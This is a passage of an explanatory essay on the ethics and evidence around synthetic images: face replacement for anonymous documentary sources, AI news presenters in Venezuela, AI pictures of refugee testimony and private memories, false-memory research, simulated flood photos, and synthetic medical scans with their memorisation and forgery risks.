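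The main reason to use face replacement is that it conveys emotion better than these other methods. Blurring and silhouettes hide the person's expression, and an actor replaces it with their own. France didn't want 90 minutes of "blurs and boxes and black bars and dark shadows". In a long film with 22 people to protect, viewers also need to be able to tell them apart.

Blurring a face is cheap, but replacing one takes more work and money. France's team spent almost a year on research and painstaking labour, though part of that time went into inventing a method that Laney now sells to other film-makers as a service. The BBC says that face replacement added to its budget and that the notices cost nothing, but it gives no figure for the replacement. The crew also had to film all three main interviews and the replacement faces on one day, under identical conditions, and much earlier than usual,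 before the film-makers knew everything they would want to ask. One man's beard caused further trouble because it had no sharp edge for the software to learn, so the team had to test various beards against his.

Viewers understand blurring better than any synthetic method. They know what it is for and can see that somebody has applied it.

CBC's choice of familiar methods was therefore sensible for one source in a short news report. Face replacement makes more sense when a long film depends on people who cannot show their faces and whose expressions matter to the story. Gordon was happy with the result but would hate film-makers to adopt face replacement "as a default". The BBC worries that if anonymity becomes easy to provide, producers will grant it to people they should press to speak openly.

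### Whether somebody could recover the original face

Researchers disagree about how well face replacement protects people. Muştu and Ekenel (2025), in *Assessing the Use of Face Swapping Methods as Face Anonymizers in Videos*, found that it hides identities effectively and produces consistent results as a face moves. But in an earlier study, *Fantômas*, Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2022) tested 15 ways of anonymising faces and found 11 of them at least partly reversible.

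*FaceTracer* (2024) describes software for catching fraudsters who appear on video with somebody else's face. It extracts the fraudster's identity mostly from the hair, face shape, cheeks, forehead and bridge of the nose, which face replacement changes only slightly. *IDRetracor* (2024) presents a method for reconstructing the original face, and argues that existing face-replacement techniques inevitably leave some of that face in the result.

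These results may be compatible, since a disguise can defeat ordinary face recognition and still fail against software built to undo it. Attackers in such tests also have advantages. In one of its main tests, *FaceTracer* had trained on the same replacement methods it was tested against, while a security service trying to unmask people in a documentary may not know which method the film-makers used. But a security service may already have photographs of its suspects, in which case it would only need to find the closest match on a short list, not reconstruct a face. And a film-maker can't recall a film when better software appears. Where the danger is grave, it would be prudent to change or blur the hair and the outline of the head as well as the face.

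*PerFace* (2025) points out that people may still see the same person in the original and altered pictures even when a recognition system classifies them as two different people. Anya and CBC's fraud victim needed to hide from relatives. France's promise about mothers was therefore a better standard than a recognition score, and a production could test it by showing the disguised footage to a trusted person who knows the subject well.

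### How viewers have reacted since the BBC's film

There is little research on how viewers respond to hidden faces. *Investigating the Perception of Facial Anonymization Techniques in 360° Videos* (2024) compared face replacement with blurring and with blocking out the face. In their comments, participants called face replacement natural 11 times but reported discomfort eight times. In six comments, participants wondered whether anyone had really hidden the faces, a worry specific to face replacement because the change was so hard to see. On an ordinary screen, participants found face replacement the most pleasant technique but did not prefer it.

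In *StyleGAN as a Utility-Preserving Face De-identification Method* (2022), participants ranked four ways of hiding other people in pictures. Face replacement had an average rank of 2.33 and blurring 2.40, effectively a tie. Ratings of comfort and preference give a film-maker little evidence of whether viewers will believe a witness.

Public reaction can be much harsher than these figures suggest. In February 2026 Netflix released *The Investigation of Lucy Letby*, about a British nurse convicted of murdering seven babies. PetaPixel's *These AI Avatars in a Netflix True Crime Doc Are Disturbing Viewers* (2026) reports that two interviewees, the mother of one victim and a friend of Letby's, appeared with the label "digitally anonymized". Viewers said they were "weirded out" or "confused", according to IBTimes UK's *Netflix's Lucy Letby Doc Sparks Outrage Over AI Usage* (2026). TV Guide's *Lucy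 Letby Netflix documentary slammed for ‘AI’ interview with victim’s mum* could not establish whether the film-makers had altered only the women's faces and voices or animated them entirely.

People who complain online are not a representative sample. But the label disclosed only that the women's identities were hidden, not what was still real, and anyone watching a bereaved mother wants to know whether the grief on screen is hers. The BBC's narrator and France's first 20 shots helped viewers more with this.

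### AI presenters in Venezuela

A newsreader's face matters less to the audience than a witness's does, so a newsroom can replace the whole person. In August 2024, during a crackdown that followed Venezuela's disputed presidential election, the Colombia-based journalism organisation Connectas launched Operación Retuit, a newscast with two synthetic presenters, El Pana ("the friend") and La Chama ("the girl"). The pair delivered news from a dozen independent outlets, according to Reuters' *Venezuela's newest news agency says AI anchors protect reporters amid government crackdown* (2024). Real journalists wrote the scripts, and about 20 news sites posted the four-minute programme on social media (Rueda, 2024). In The Week's *How AI is offering journalists protection from persecution in Venezuela*, Connectas's director, Carlos Huertas, said that being on camera was "no longer so sensible". One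 of the presenters told viewers that the two of them weren't real.

CBC's worry about false impressions of character applies less here, because nobody is giving testimony and the news is as reliable as the outlets that reported it. Viewers still need to know which outlets those are, because anyone can make an AI presenter. Caracas Chronicles' *Venezuelan Journalists Use AI to Report Quality News Without Getting Caught* (2024) reports that government-sponsored campaigns had used AI newsreaders to spread false stories a year earlier.

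The newscast was still running in January 2025, when *Venezuela's Journalists Adopt AI Avatars to Avoid Censorship* (Salamanca, 2025) described it. It is hard to tell whether using avatars spared anyone arrest, because nobody knows whom the authorities would have detained if real presenters had read the news. The danger to journalists has outlasted the government that prompted the project. Venezuela released 19 jailed journalists at the end of 2025, according to iMEdD Lab, a journalism organisation. In January 2026, the United States invaded and captured President Nicolás Maduro. RNW Media's *Venezuela* (2026) reports that within days the authorities detained at least 14 journalists and media workers, deported one and later released the others. César Batiz, editor of the news site El Pitazo, told the Reuters Institute that he would not celebrate until he and his colleagues could work freely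 in the country.

The authorities also searched the detained journalists' equipment and phones. A synthetic presenter protects the person who would have read the news, but not the reporters who gather it, whose phones may hold the names of everyone who spoke to them.

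## Picturing testimony, memory and the future

Face replacement needs footage, but often a campaigner has only what somebody remembers, or what a scientific model predicts about a future event. Neither contains enough detail for a photorealistic picture. A man who remembers a guard shouting at him may not remember the guard's boots, but the picture has to show boots, so the image generator will invent them. How much viewers can learn from such a picture depends largely on who filled these gaps and whether viewers can tell.

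### Making *Exhibit A-i*

From 2012, Australia sent asylum seekers who had arrived by boat to camps in the Pacific, on Nauru and on Papua New Guinea's Manus Island. The law firm Maurice Blackburn prepared a class action arguing that detaining them indefinitely was unlawful. It spent over 300 hours gathering testimony and filed 59 witness statements with the court. In 2021 the High Court ruled in another case that indefinite immigration detention was lawful, and the class action collapsed. The firm would normally have archived the file for seven years and then thrown it away, but almost all the witnesses urged the lawyers to find another way to share their testimony.

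In 2023 the firm published 32 of the statements with synthetic pictures, under the title *Exhibit A-i: The Refugee Account*. Inside Imaging, a photography news site, describes how the advertising agency Howatson+Company made the pictures. The team chose a key passage from a statement and typed words from it into Midjourney, a commercial image generator, to get a first draft. The witness then pointed out errors in the draft, including the colour of the tents, the local plants and the expressions on the guards' faces, and a designer corrected them. Whiteman reports that this took up to a week for each witness. ABA Journal's *Generative AI creates fake images that bring to life real stories* reports that there were 134 finished images, which the firm put in a book and on a website and showed to members of Parliament.

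Correcting the pictures was hard on the witnesses. Only the agency's creative director, a designer and a lawyer whom the witnesses had known for years joined them in the sessions, which sometimes had to pause for breaks. One woman had not told even her family the full story. Another, whom the ABA Journal calls Arina, cried for two hours after seeing the first drafts and had trouble sleeping during the consultation, but she still wanted the pictures to accompany her statement. Maurice Blackburn says that a reference group led by the witnesses helped them stay in control. That is a sensible safeguard, but a witness still has to go over the assault again to correct a picture of it.

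Saman (an alias), an Iranian refugee who spent nine months on Manus, told Whiteman that his pictures were very close to reality. His statement was mostly about daily hardships. He remembered patching holes in his mosquito net at night, and officers fumigating the tents without checking whether anyone was inside.

### The claim to visual evidence

Howatson+Company (2023) wrote in its entry for an advertising award that survivors had generated "the first visual evidence of their experiences". It had consulted photojournalists so that the pictures would match the composition and quality of real photography, and had placed the pictures in editorial stock libraries alongside real photojournalism. Maurice Blackburn likewise called the project the first visual account of life in the camps. That is wrong, because a detained refugee's film from Manus had come out in 2017, and the photojournalists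 Brian Cassey and Matthew Abbott had worked on the island.

Cassey, who had photographed asylum seekers there three times, told Inside Imaging that the pictures looked nothing like the place. He objected most to a silhouette of a man hanging from a tree. The misty setting looked to him like North America or Europe, and he could see no connection between the image and the testimony beside it. Abbott accepted the project as activism but preferred illustrations, which had moved him just as much and which nobody mistakes for a record of the event. A third photographer, David Dare Parker, thought pictures based on eyewitness testimony might be comparable to police sketches, though he called the image of the guards an emotive cliché of evil.

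Saman and Cassey could both be right. Saman was judging pictures of his own experience, and a witness checking a draft will probably look hardest at what mattered most to him and may not notice the trees. If nobody specifies the background, the model generates one based on its training pictures, which would explain the mist. The agency consulted a photojournalist who had worked on Nauru, so if Cassey's criticism is fair, having an expert on the project was not enough, and someone who knows the place has to check every background.

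Havlin's *How AI raises new as well as age-old questions about 'documentary' photography* (2023) gives the best defence of the method. Jess Crombie, a humanitarian consultant, argues there that the process matters more than the resulting picture. People who had lived through detention made the editorial decisions, which is arguably more authentic than an outsider taking photographs for a couple of days. This is a good argument that the pictures present the detainees' own account, but it doesn't establish that the account is true, and an outsider's photograph has the advantage of not depending on anyone's memory. D&AD, the design awards body where Havlin works, reached a similar view. Its judges moved the book from documentary to conceptual photography and shortlisted it there.

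A picture made in this way can show what a witness says happened and, if the makers keep the drafts and corrections, roughly how the witness remembers the scene looking. It can't confirm that the event took place. An investigator also can't enlarge the background to identify a guard or count the tents, because the generator made them up. The evidence is in the statements, which lawyers took for use in court. If several people independently describe the same leaking tents, that is some reason to believe them, but the tents may look the same across 134 pictures because the same designers and software produced them all.

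The makers blurred this difference when they put the images in stock libraries. The Guardian's website republished some with camera icons and captions that called them photographs, although it also said that they were AI-generated. Hany Farid, an expert in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told the ABA Journal that leaving the images themselves unmarked was a mistake. The agency insisted that the project had been very clear about its use of AI, but the website's disclaimer appeared only after Inside Imaging had asked about ethics and Amnesty's Colombia images had been criticised. The ABA Journal also raises the possibility that officials could use the same tools to show a less harrowing camp. Readers would then have to rely on the statements, since neither set of pictures could prove what the camp was like.

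### Rebuilding a private memory

The design studio Domestic Data Streamers uses a similar method for memories that nobody needs to prove. Its *Synthetic Memories* (2023) describes recreating moments of which no picture exists, such as a childhood adventure or a train journey through a landscape that has since disappeared. An interviewer asks the participant to describe the memory, and a prompter turns the description into instructions for an image generator. The participant says what looks wrong, and they try again until the participant is satisfied. A session takes 45 minutes to an hour, and the participant keeps a print. The studio began experimenting in October 2022 and first tested the method in homes for the elderly. It has since worked with refugees in Greece and migrants in São Paulo.

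Unlike the agency behind *Exhibit A-i*, the studio deliberately avoids photorealism. It obscures faces and other details so that nobody confuses the result with a photograph. It also argues that memories are hazy, and that a picture more precise than the memory could distort it. Someone who remembers a grandmother's kitchen but not its tiles gets a blur where the tiles would be. This largely solves the problem of the guard's boots. However, a plain watercolour style would be safer, because the studio's style also borrows from old photographs, and a faded, blurry kitchen could pass for a real snapshot in a family album.

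The best-documented participant is Edward, a 72-year-old Londoner with early Alzheimer's disease. In December 2024 the studio worked with Google's arts division and the University of Toronto to reconstruct three of his memories. According to Google's *Exploring AI's creative potential in dementia care*, one picture shows him hitchhiking in Spain with a friend and includes the leather jacket and rucksack he had described.

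### Results in dementia care

Sessions like Edward's build on reminiscence therapy, in which a carer uses photographs, music or objects to get a person with dementia talking about the past. Photographs from 50 or 60 years ago may not exist, but an image generator can supply substitutes. Domestic Data Streamers says it is studying whether convincing images of the past can slow degenerative disease. Neither the studio nor Google gives any figures to support such an effect, and Google describes only one participant.

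In a separate project in Singapore, reported in *Rememo*, Seah, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five care staff in two nursing homes a tool that turns illustrated prompt cards into pictures. A resident picks cards, such as "soccer" or "children", and a member of staff scans them, adds details, checks the picture and decides whether to show it. Over two weeks, the staff held 26 sessions with 21 residents, generated 151 images and printed 50 of them.

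The staff said that residents recalled dates, places and people, and pointed out where a picture differed from their memory. One resident who was usually silent began to talk and listen to others. One therapy assistant said her residents thought the pictures were about 70–80% accurate. Residents with more severe impairment showed little change.

All of this is the impression of five staff members, one of whom co-wrote the paper. Six of the 21 residents had no cognitive impairment. Seah and colleagues took no clinical measurements. They also had no comparison group, so ordinary pictures might have worked as well. They cite earlier research in which generic photographs drew out more personal stories than people's own photographs, which tended to work like a memory test. A care home could therefore try an archive photograph of an old street before generating an image.

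The project's designers also made the opposite choice about style. They wanted the pictures to look like the old photographs that therapists already used, and feared that abstract or highly stylised images would confuse residents. Staff at one home looked up what an old hospital had looked like and compared the generated image with it.

*Generative artificial intelligence–assisted visual art therapy improves cognition, anxiety, and depression* (Zhuo, Wang and Zhuo, 2026) reports the largest measured improvements, from a study in China that enrolled 80 older people with mild cognitive impairment, 72 of whom completed it. Half attended 12 weekly group sessions of about 70 minutes. In the first three weeks, they described people, places or events they missed and chose the AI-generated picture that best matched the memory. After the 12 weeks, their scores on a standard cognitive test were 1.36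 standard deviations better than the control group's, and they were still 1.08 better three months later. Their anxiety and depression also fell.

These effects are very large, and there are good reasons not to credit them to the pictures. The researchers assigned people to groups by neighbourhood, not at random. The control group had only the usual community activities, while the other group also had about 14 hours of guided conversation in small groups. Zhuo and colleagues themselves attribute the benefit to the programme as a whole. The study also excluded people with diagnosed dementia, so it provides little evidence about somebody like Edward.

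### Edited pictures and false memories

A picture that helps someone remember may also change what they remember. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) tested this on 200 adults in the United States, randomly split into four groups of 50. Everyone looked through 24 pictures for two minutes, including news photographs and scenes of daily life, and then played Pac-Man for two minutes. Each group then saw a different second set, labelled as AI-enhanced. For two of the groups, the researchers had used AI to alter 12 of the 24 pictures, for example by adding a military vehicle or changing a woman's expression.

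Participants then answered a question about each original picture, with the important detail masked. They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and the researchers counted each wrong answer as a false memory.

| What the group saw second | Average false memories, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| The original pictures again | 2.3 |
| Five-second AI videos made from the originals | 2.8 |
| AI-edited pictures | 3.8 |
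| AI videos made from the edited pictures | 4.6 |

Edited pictures produced 1.67 times as many false memories as the originals, and videos of edited pictures produced 2.05 times as many. People who saw those videos were more confident in their false memories, rating their confidence at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.5 for people who saw the originals. Some of the wrong answers must be ordinary forgetting or guesswork, since people who saw only the originals made more than two mistakes on average. Editing added about one and a half errors for still pictures and a little over two for videos.

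The label did not prevent this, but every group saw it, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done worse without it. The label also didn't specify what had changed. A caption such as "we added the military vehicle" might work better, but the experiment didn't test one.

The result applies only partly to a participant who guides the picture. The people in the experiment saw each scene for about five seconds, had no personal connection with it and took no part in the editing. Edward described his own life before he saw any picture, and he could reject a wrong jacket, which should protect him against errors he notices. His situation is riskier in other ways. He may remember the minor details of a roadside from 50 years ago no better than people remember a scene they saw for five seconds, and he has no original to compare with the picture. He can also keep looking at the picture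 for years. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspect that people who edit their own pictures may eventually forget having done so, and call for an experiment to test this.

The closest evidence comes from interviews in *I'm happy even though it's not real* (Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2026), which asked 12 people in Australia to edit personal photographs with AI. All 12 noticed new details or made new associations as they worked, but eight worried that convincing edits could change their memories. One woman had been photographed in a friend's hat after the two swapped. She used the software to replace it with her own, then realised that in a few years she might forget the swap. Another used it to tidy some birthday balloons. It misspelled "Birthday" and changed other parts of the background, yet she said the new version matched her memory better, because the balloons had been neat when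 she first came into the room.

Wu and colleagues didn't test anyone's memory, so these are fears and impressions. But the balloons show that a participant can approve a picture containing things that never existed. Guidance makes a picture fit what the person feels was true, but doesn't ensure that it's accurate.

How much this matters depends on what the memory is for. Seah and colleagues argue that therapy aims at connection and conversation rather than exact recall, which seems right when nobody will rely on the details. But their argument works poorly for a refugee whose asylum claim is still open. If a session with an image generator altered even a minor detail of the refugee's account, an official could treat the inconsistency as a lie. It would be safer for the refugee to wait until the claim is decided before using one.

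### Floods on familiar streets

No witness can correct a picture of the future, or a synthetic portrait showing how one of Argentina's missing grandchildren might look as an adult. Whoever makes such images has to rely on a model of what is likely.

*This Climate Does Not Exist*, a website that the Montreal AI institute Mila launched in 2021, shows people a street they know under floodwater. Schmidt, Luccioni and colleagues (2021), in *ClimateGAN*, describe the software. It starts with a real street photograph from Google and splits the work between two neural networks:

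1. The Masker decides which parts of the photograph would be under water. It first estimates how far away everything is and what each object is. Few places have matching photographs from before and during a flood, so the team trained it on 5,540 ordinary photographs and about 20,000 images from a virtual town that they had flooded to a depth of roughly one metre.
2. The Painter fills that area with water that reflects the sky and buildings. It learned from 1,200 real photographs of floods, while another network tried to tell its output from the real thing.

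The software then copies the rest of the original photograph back. If *m* is 1 where the Masker has put water and 0 everywhere else, then for every pixel:

final = *m* × painted + (1 − *m*) × original

The houses and sky are still photographic, and only the water is AI-generated. This makes the picture more faithful to the street but also easier to mistake for a news photograph.

The Masker estimates where water would lie if a flood came, not whether one will come, so the resulting image is not a forecast. *Visualizing the Consequences of Climate Change Using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2019), an early proposal from the same project, proposed tying each picture to a climate model's prediction of whether the place would flood in 2050. Without such a link, the software can show a flooded street at the top of a hill. A responsible caption would give the year, the likelihood of a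 flood and its expected depth, and name the model that produced these figures.

These pictures are meant to make climate change feel less distant, so that people act. Schmidt and colleagues cite earlier research in which images of extreme weather were especially likely to prompt changes in behaviour. But they evaluated their software and the quality of its pictures, not whether viewers became more concerned or did anything differently. The 2019 proposal calls the effect on behaviour a hope, which is still a fair description. To justify the synthetic picture, researchers would have to compare it with a real photograph of a flood in the same town, or with an ordinary flood map, and record how many viewers of each later checked their insurance or went to a council meeting. If the photograph worked as well, there would be little reason to use a synthetic one.

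### Rules for an accurate reconstruction

The first rule, which follows from the false-memory experiment, is that interviewers should record the full account before anyone sees a picture and never revise it to match the picture. *Exhibit A-i* met this condition because the statements already existed for the court case. Interviewers should also ask open questions before they show a draft. Asking "What colour were the tents?" is better than showing a green tent and asking whether it looks right. Even the wording of a question can change the answer, and a photorealistic draft is probably a stronger suggestion. In a classic study that Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe, people who had watched a film of a car accident gave different estimates of the speed depending on whether the question used "hit" or "smashed".

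Next, the makers should list everything visible in the picture and where each item came from. The list for a picture of the fumigation Saman described might begin like this. Only the first row comes from his account, and the others are invented examples.

| Detail | Source | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Officers fumigate a tent without checking inside | The witness's statement | Keep |
| The tent is green canvas | The witness, before seeing a draft; a photograph of the camp agrees | Keep |
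| There are two officers | The witness is unsure of the number | Show the spray and one arm |
| The officers look cruel | The generator | Turn the faces away |
| Palm trees stand behind the tent | The generator | Remove, or check against photographs |

Gaps in a witness's account are more serious when they affect who gets blamed. A generator should not be used to fill in how many people took part in an attack, what uniforms they wore or what weapons they carried, because viewers may judge who was guilty from these details. If the witness doesn't know a detail, the picture should omit it. A wrong tree does less harm, though Cassey's reaction suggests that it can make people who know the place lose trust in a project. Someone other than the witness, ideally another former detainee, should check the finished picture for such mistakes.

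The makers should disclose in the caption whatever they invented and kept in the picture. "AI illustration" is too vague. A better caption would be "An AI drawing from one man's account. He described the tent and the spraying. We invented the background." If the list of inventions is too long for a caption, the picture probably contains too much detail.

The style should also make it obvious that the picture is a reconstruction, which is why WITNESS's guidance accepts AI visuals of testimony only as openly artistic work. Charcoal, flat colour or a visibly unfinished background would all do this. The Singapore therapists' reason for choosing photorealism applies only to residents whom a stylised picture might confuse, and a member of staff was there to explain. A print should say on the front that it is an AI picture of a memory, because a grandchild may find it 20 years later with nobody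 there to explain it.

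## Making medical images for training and teaching

Hospitals and researchers generate synthetic scans and skin photographs because real images are scarce or hard to share. They use the synthetic images mainly to train classifiers, models that sort images by diagnosis, and sometimes to teach clinicians. Pesapane, D'Amelio and colleagues (2025) note in *The Role of Synthetic Data and Generative AI in Breast Imaging* that collections of breast scans contain few young women and few rare cancers, and that privacy rules restrict what hospitals can share. O'Malley, Veenhuizen and Ahmed (2024) write in *Ensuring Appropriate Representation in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Medical Imagery* that medical textbooks show too little darker skin. Even among more than 15,000 skin images, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) found only five that doctors had diagnosed as melanoma with high confidence, as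 they report in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*.

If most of the melanoma photographs in such a collection show light skin, a classifier trained on it may treat light skin as a sign of melanoma and miss the disease in people with darker skin.

### Adding the missing cases

The method has four steps:

1. Train a generator on real images, together with the diagnosis and, where the records include them, the patient's sex, age, skin tone or hospital. Some teams adapt an existing text-to-image model instead.
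2. Generate the cases that the collection lacks.
3. Add them to the real images and train the classifier.
4. Test the classifier on real patients only, ideally from a hospital that supplied no training images.

The last step matters because a classifier could do well on synthetic test images merely by recognising the generator's habits.

Ktena and colleagues, most of them at Google, generated equal numbers of images for each group, such as men and women, but kept each disease as common as it was in the real data. If α is the share of real images, training the classifier means minimising

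α × (average error on real images) + (1 − α) × (average error on synthetic images)

They tried several mixes of real and synthetic images and kept the one that worked best, which was half synthetic for slides of lymph-node tissue, three-quarters synthetic for skin photographs and entirely synthetic for chest X-rays.

### Results on real patients

On tissue slides from a hospital the classifier had not seen, the best version was 48.5% more accurate, in relative terms, than a classifier trained on unaltered real images. But it was only 3.2% better than one trained on real images with randomly shifted colours, a method that needs far fewer resources. For chest X-rays from a second institution, the average score rose by 5.2% and the gap between men and women shrank by 44.6%.

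In the dermatology experiment, which produced the most striking figures, the team trained a classifier for 27 skin conditions on images of American patients, after removing images until no more than 100 came from men. Synthetic images raised the share of dangerous skin cancers that the classifier caught by 27.3% among American patients and by 63.5% among Australian ones. The design probably helped with the Australian patients, because the generator had already learned from Australian photographs, though without their diagnoses, and because men, who were scarce in the training set, were common in the Australian one.

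The evidence on skin tone is more limited. Fairness across skin tones improved or stayed the same, but the team could test this only on the American patients because the Australian and Colombian collections had no skin-tone labels. The team also used the Fitzpatrick scale, which critics consider less accurate for darker skin.

In the strongest later study, *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) adapted the image generator Stable Diffusion using about 67,000 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, of which only 2,452 showed Asian patients. They turned each radiologist's summary into prompts for both sexes and four racial or ethnic groups, and kept the 565,154 images in which other software recognised the requested sex, race and age. Nearly all the rejected prompts failed on race. This check may narrow the variety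 within each group, because it keeps only images typical enough for the software to recognise.

The team tested its classifiers on more than 137,000 real X-rays from five institutions. Each classifier's score was the chance that it would rank a random patient with a disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training on a mix of real and synthetic images raised the score by 2.7% on average but made no difference on two of the five test sets. Training first on synthetic images and then on real ones raised it by 6.5%, for example from 0.661 to 0.726 on a collection from the US National Institutes of Health.

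With this order of training, using fewer than 10,000 real images in the second stage matched the result of training on all 67,000 real images and nothing else. But the generator had already learned from the full set, so this doesn't mean a hospital could manage with only 10,000.

Moroianu and colleagues also measured how often the classifier marked sick patients as healthy. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups narrowed by an average of 19.3% but was still very wide in places. For Boston patients grouped by sex and age, it fell from 61 percentage points to 52. On one outside collection, the gap in overall scores between such groups grew slightly, from 0.295 to 0.315.

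### Where synthetic images fail

Other recent results are less encouraging. *Does DCGAN-Based Synthetic Augmentation Improve Brain Tumor MRI Classification?* (2026) reports no measurable gain from adding synthetic scans when everything else stayed the same, though it used an older type of generator. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) tested several newer generators on images of physical trauma. They did not consistently beat AugMix, a program that makes altered copies of real pictures, even in a follow-up test that added synthetic images to 500 real ones per class to reach 2,000.

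Replacing real images with synthetic ones is riskier than adding synthetic ones to them. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) reports that adding synthetic images to real embryo images used in fertility treatment could improve a classifier. But when synthetic images replaced more than 60% of the real ones, accuracy fell significantly in every model.

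Synthetic images can also do harm if they are medically wrong. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) describes earlier work by Wang and colleagues, whose generator often produced inaccurate pictures of skin disease that made diagnosis worse. After the images were corrected using experts' feedback, accuracy improved by 9 to 14 percentage points. A classifier can also learn to rely on flaws that only synthetic images have. *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) warns that this risk grows with the share of synthetic images, and that images that look typical by a statistical measure may still be poor training material.

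Synthetic images seem most useful when a classifier is used at a new hospital or on types of patient that were rare in its training data. They help less with patients like those in the original collection, and the benefit depends heavily on the generator. Researchers should therefore compare them with simple alterations of the real images, such as rotation and colour changes, before taking on the privacy risks of a generator.

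### When a model copies a patient

Pesapane and colleagues write that institutions can share synthetic images freely because the images don't correspond to real individuals. This is true only if the generator has not memorised its training data. Memorisation means that a model reproduces a patient's image closely enough to identify its source.

Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, measured how often diffusion models memorise patient images. They trained models on four collections and generated as many images as each training set contained. On average, the models had memorised 37.2% of the training images, and 68.7% of the synthetic images were copies. The table gives the results for one family of models. Its last column shows the results when the team randomly flipped and slightly rotated the images during training.

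| Collection | Training images | Training images memorised | Synthetic images that were copies | Memorised with flips and rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart artery CT | 242 | 40.5% | 83.1% | 36.0% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 48.2% | 87.4% | 27.1% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 30.8% | 51.0% | 6.3% |
| X-ray | 10,000 | 32.6% | 54.5% | 5.6% |

To find copies, Dar and colleagues trained a second network to turn each image into a short list of numbers. The network learned to give similar numbers to an image and its flipped or rotated version, and different numbers to different images. The researchers then matched each training image with its closest synthetic image, and also with its closest match among real images held back from training. They counted a synthetic image as a copy if it was more similar to its training image than 95% of the real pairs were to each other.

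This method produces some false alarms. When the team applied it to X-rays that were not used to train the generator, it still flagged 5.9% as memorised. Two experts also examined 50 of the supposed X-ray copies. Each rejected six and judged most of the rest to be copies with small structural differences, such as a missing blood vessel. One expert called only six exact copies, and the other only 13. Even so, the memorisation rates are far too high to explain as false alarms.

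A copy without a name on it can still expose someone. Dar and colleagues point to earlier software that could match two X-rays of the same patient taken at different times, even after the patient's condition had changed. Someone who had a scan of a neighbour or an employee could search a "synthetic" collection for a match and learn the diagnosis. Brain scans are particularly distinctive. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) cites research that re-identified people from the shape of their brains with 100% accuracy.

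Several measures reduce copying. Flipping and rotating the training images helped in all four collections, although it sometimes made the generated images worse. Smaller models generally memorised less. Stopping training earlier also helps, because models usually learn to make good images before they memorise many of the training images. Larger training sets reduce the share of patients affected but not necessarily the number. When Dar and colleagues increased an X-ray set from 5,000 to 20,000 images and kept the number of times the model saw each image the same, the number memorised rose from about 2,700 to 3,500.

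The strongest formal protection is differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any one patient can affect the model. *LCMem* (2025) calls it impractical for high-resolution images because it severely degrades them. Hospitals can instead delete suspected copies before publishing a collection, but they need more than one kind of detector. Software that looks for altered copies may miss a different image of the same patient, and software that recognises patients also misses some cases. Filtering protects only the published images, so if a hospital releases the generator, anyone can use it to produce unchecked images.

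Rare cases are the hardest to protect. In *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging*, Dombrowski and Kainz (2026) planted unusual marks in a few training images. The generators either lost the mark or reproduced the whole image that contained it, and did not learn to put it on a new patient. Unusual prompts tended to retrieve training images, while ordinary prompts left rare features out.

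Memorisation is a serious problem for the argument for synthetic images, which rests largely on supplying images of rare diseases and under-represented patients. A hospital with three scans of a rare tumour may ask for 300 more and get images of the same three people. Average rates of memorisation would hide this. Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* describes research, led by Moritz Knolle at the Technical University of Munich, that instead measured the risk to each patient in seven medical datasets. Imperial College London, whose researchers took part, warns that standard checks can overlook serious risks to individuals, particularly those from under-represented groups.

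### Consent to the use of scans

The people who use these images know they are synthetic, so deception is less of a concern than in a charity appeal. The patients whose scans were used to train the generator have more reason to object, and often nobody asks for their consent. *Unsupervised anomaly detection with generative adversarial networks in mammography* trained a generator on 105,948 mammograms from 22,848 patients of Asan Medical Center. The ethics board waived consent because the study used existing records. Ktena and colleagues also reused existing collections without seeking new consent, although the original studies had obtained consent.

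There are good reasons for such waivers. Some patients will have died or moved, and a collection that includes only those who reply may represent the population less well. But a waiver is easiest to defend when the scans stay within the hospital, and publishing a generator that has memorised a third of them comes close to publishing the scans. Patients whose scans are reproduced this way will probably never find out, so they can't complain as someone pictured in a public campaign could. Ethics boards should therefore treat the release of a generator or its images as a separate decision, and ask for a memorisation test that specifically covers patients with rare conditions.

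### Teaching clinicians

Trainees need to see many examples of a disease, and teaching collections have the same gaps as research ones. *Generative adversarial networks synthetic optical coherence tomography images as an education tool* reports a randomised trial with 20 medical students and 20 trainee eye doctors. Half practised for 30 minutes on a smartphone with real scans of diseases of the macula, the central part of the retina, and half with synthetic scans. A week later, the group that had practised with real scans scored 92.9 on average and the other group scored 92.3, which was not a significant difference.

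This is encouraging for a short exercise in recognising macular disease. But a trial of 40 people could miss a modest difference, and both groups scored above 90, which left little room for a difference to appear. The trial also doesn't show that the trainees would diagnose patients better in a clinic. An editorial on synthetic pictures of bowel polyps, *And Artificial Intelligence Created the Polyps…*, describes that work as "a proof of concept, not a teaching curriculum" and calls for trials that check trainees' diagnoses against laboratory results.

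Teachers also have to check each picture, because a student could memorise any errors in it. When three dermatologists assessed 488 of the synthetic skin images from Ktena and colleagues, they considered only about half good enough to diagnose. Imperfect images may still help train a classifier.

### Keeping synthetic images out of medical records

Synthetic X-rays that are realistic enough for teaching are also realistic enough for fraud. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a test of 17 radiologists in six countries. They first rated the technical quality of a set of X-rays without knowing that ChatGPT had made some of them. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 41% identified synthetic images. Once they knew that the set contained fakes, they told real from synthetic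 with 75% accuracy on average, regardless of experience.

The study's lead author, Mickael Tordjman, worries about invented fractures in lawsuits and about hackers inserting false scans into hospital records. RSNA lists two possible defences: an invisible watermark in the image and a cryptographic signature linked to the technologist who takes the X-ray. The signature seems more useful against a deliberate forger, who would use a generator that adds no watermark. With signatures, a hospital could treat any unsigned scan as suspect.

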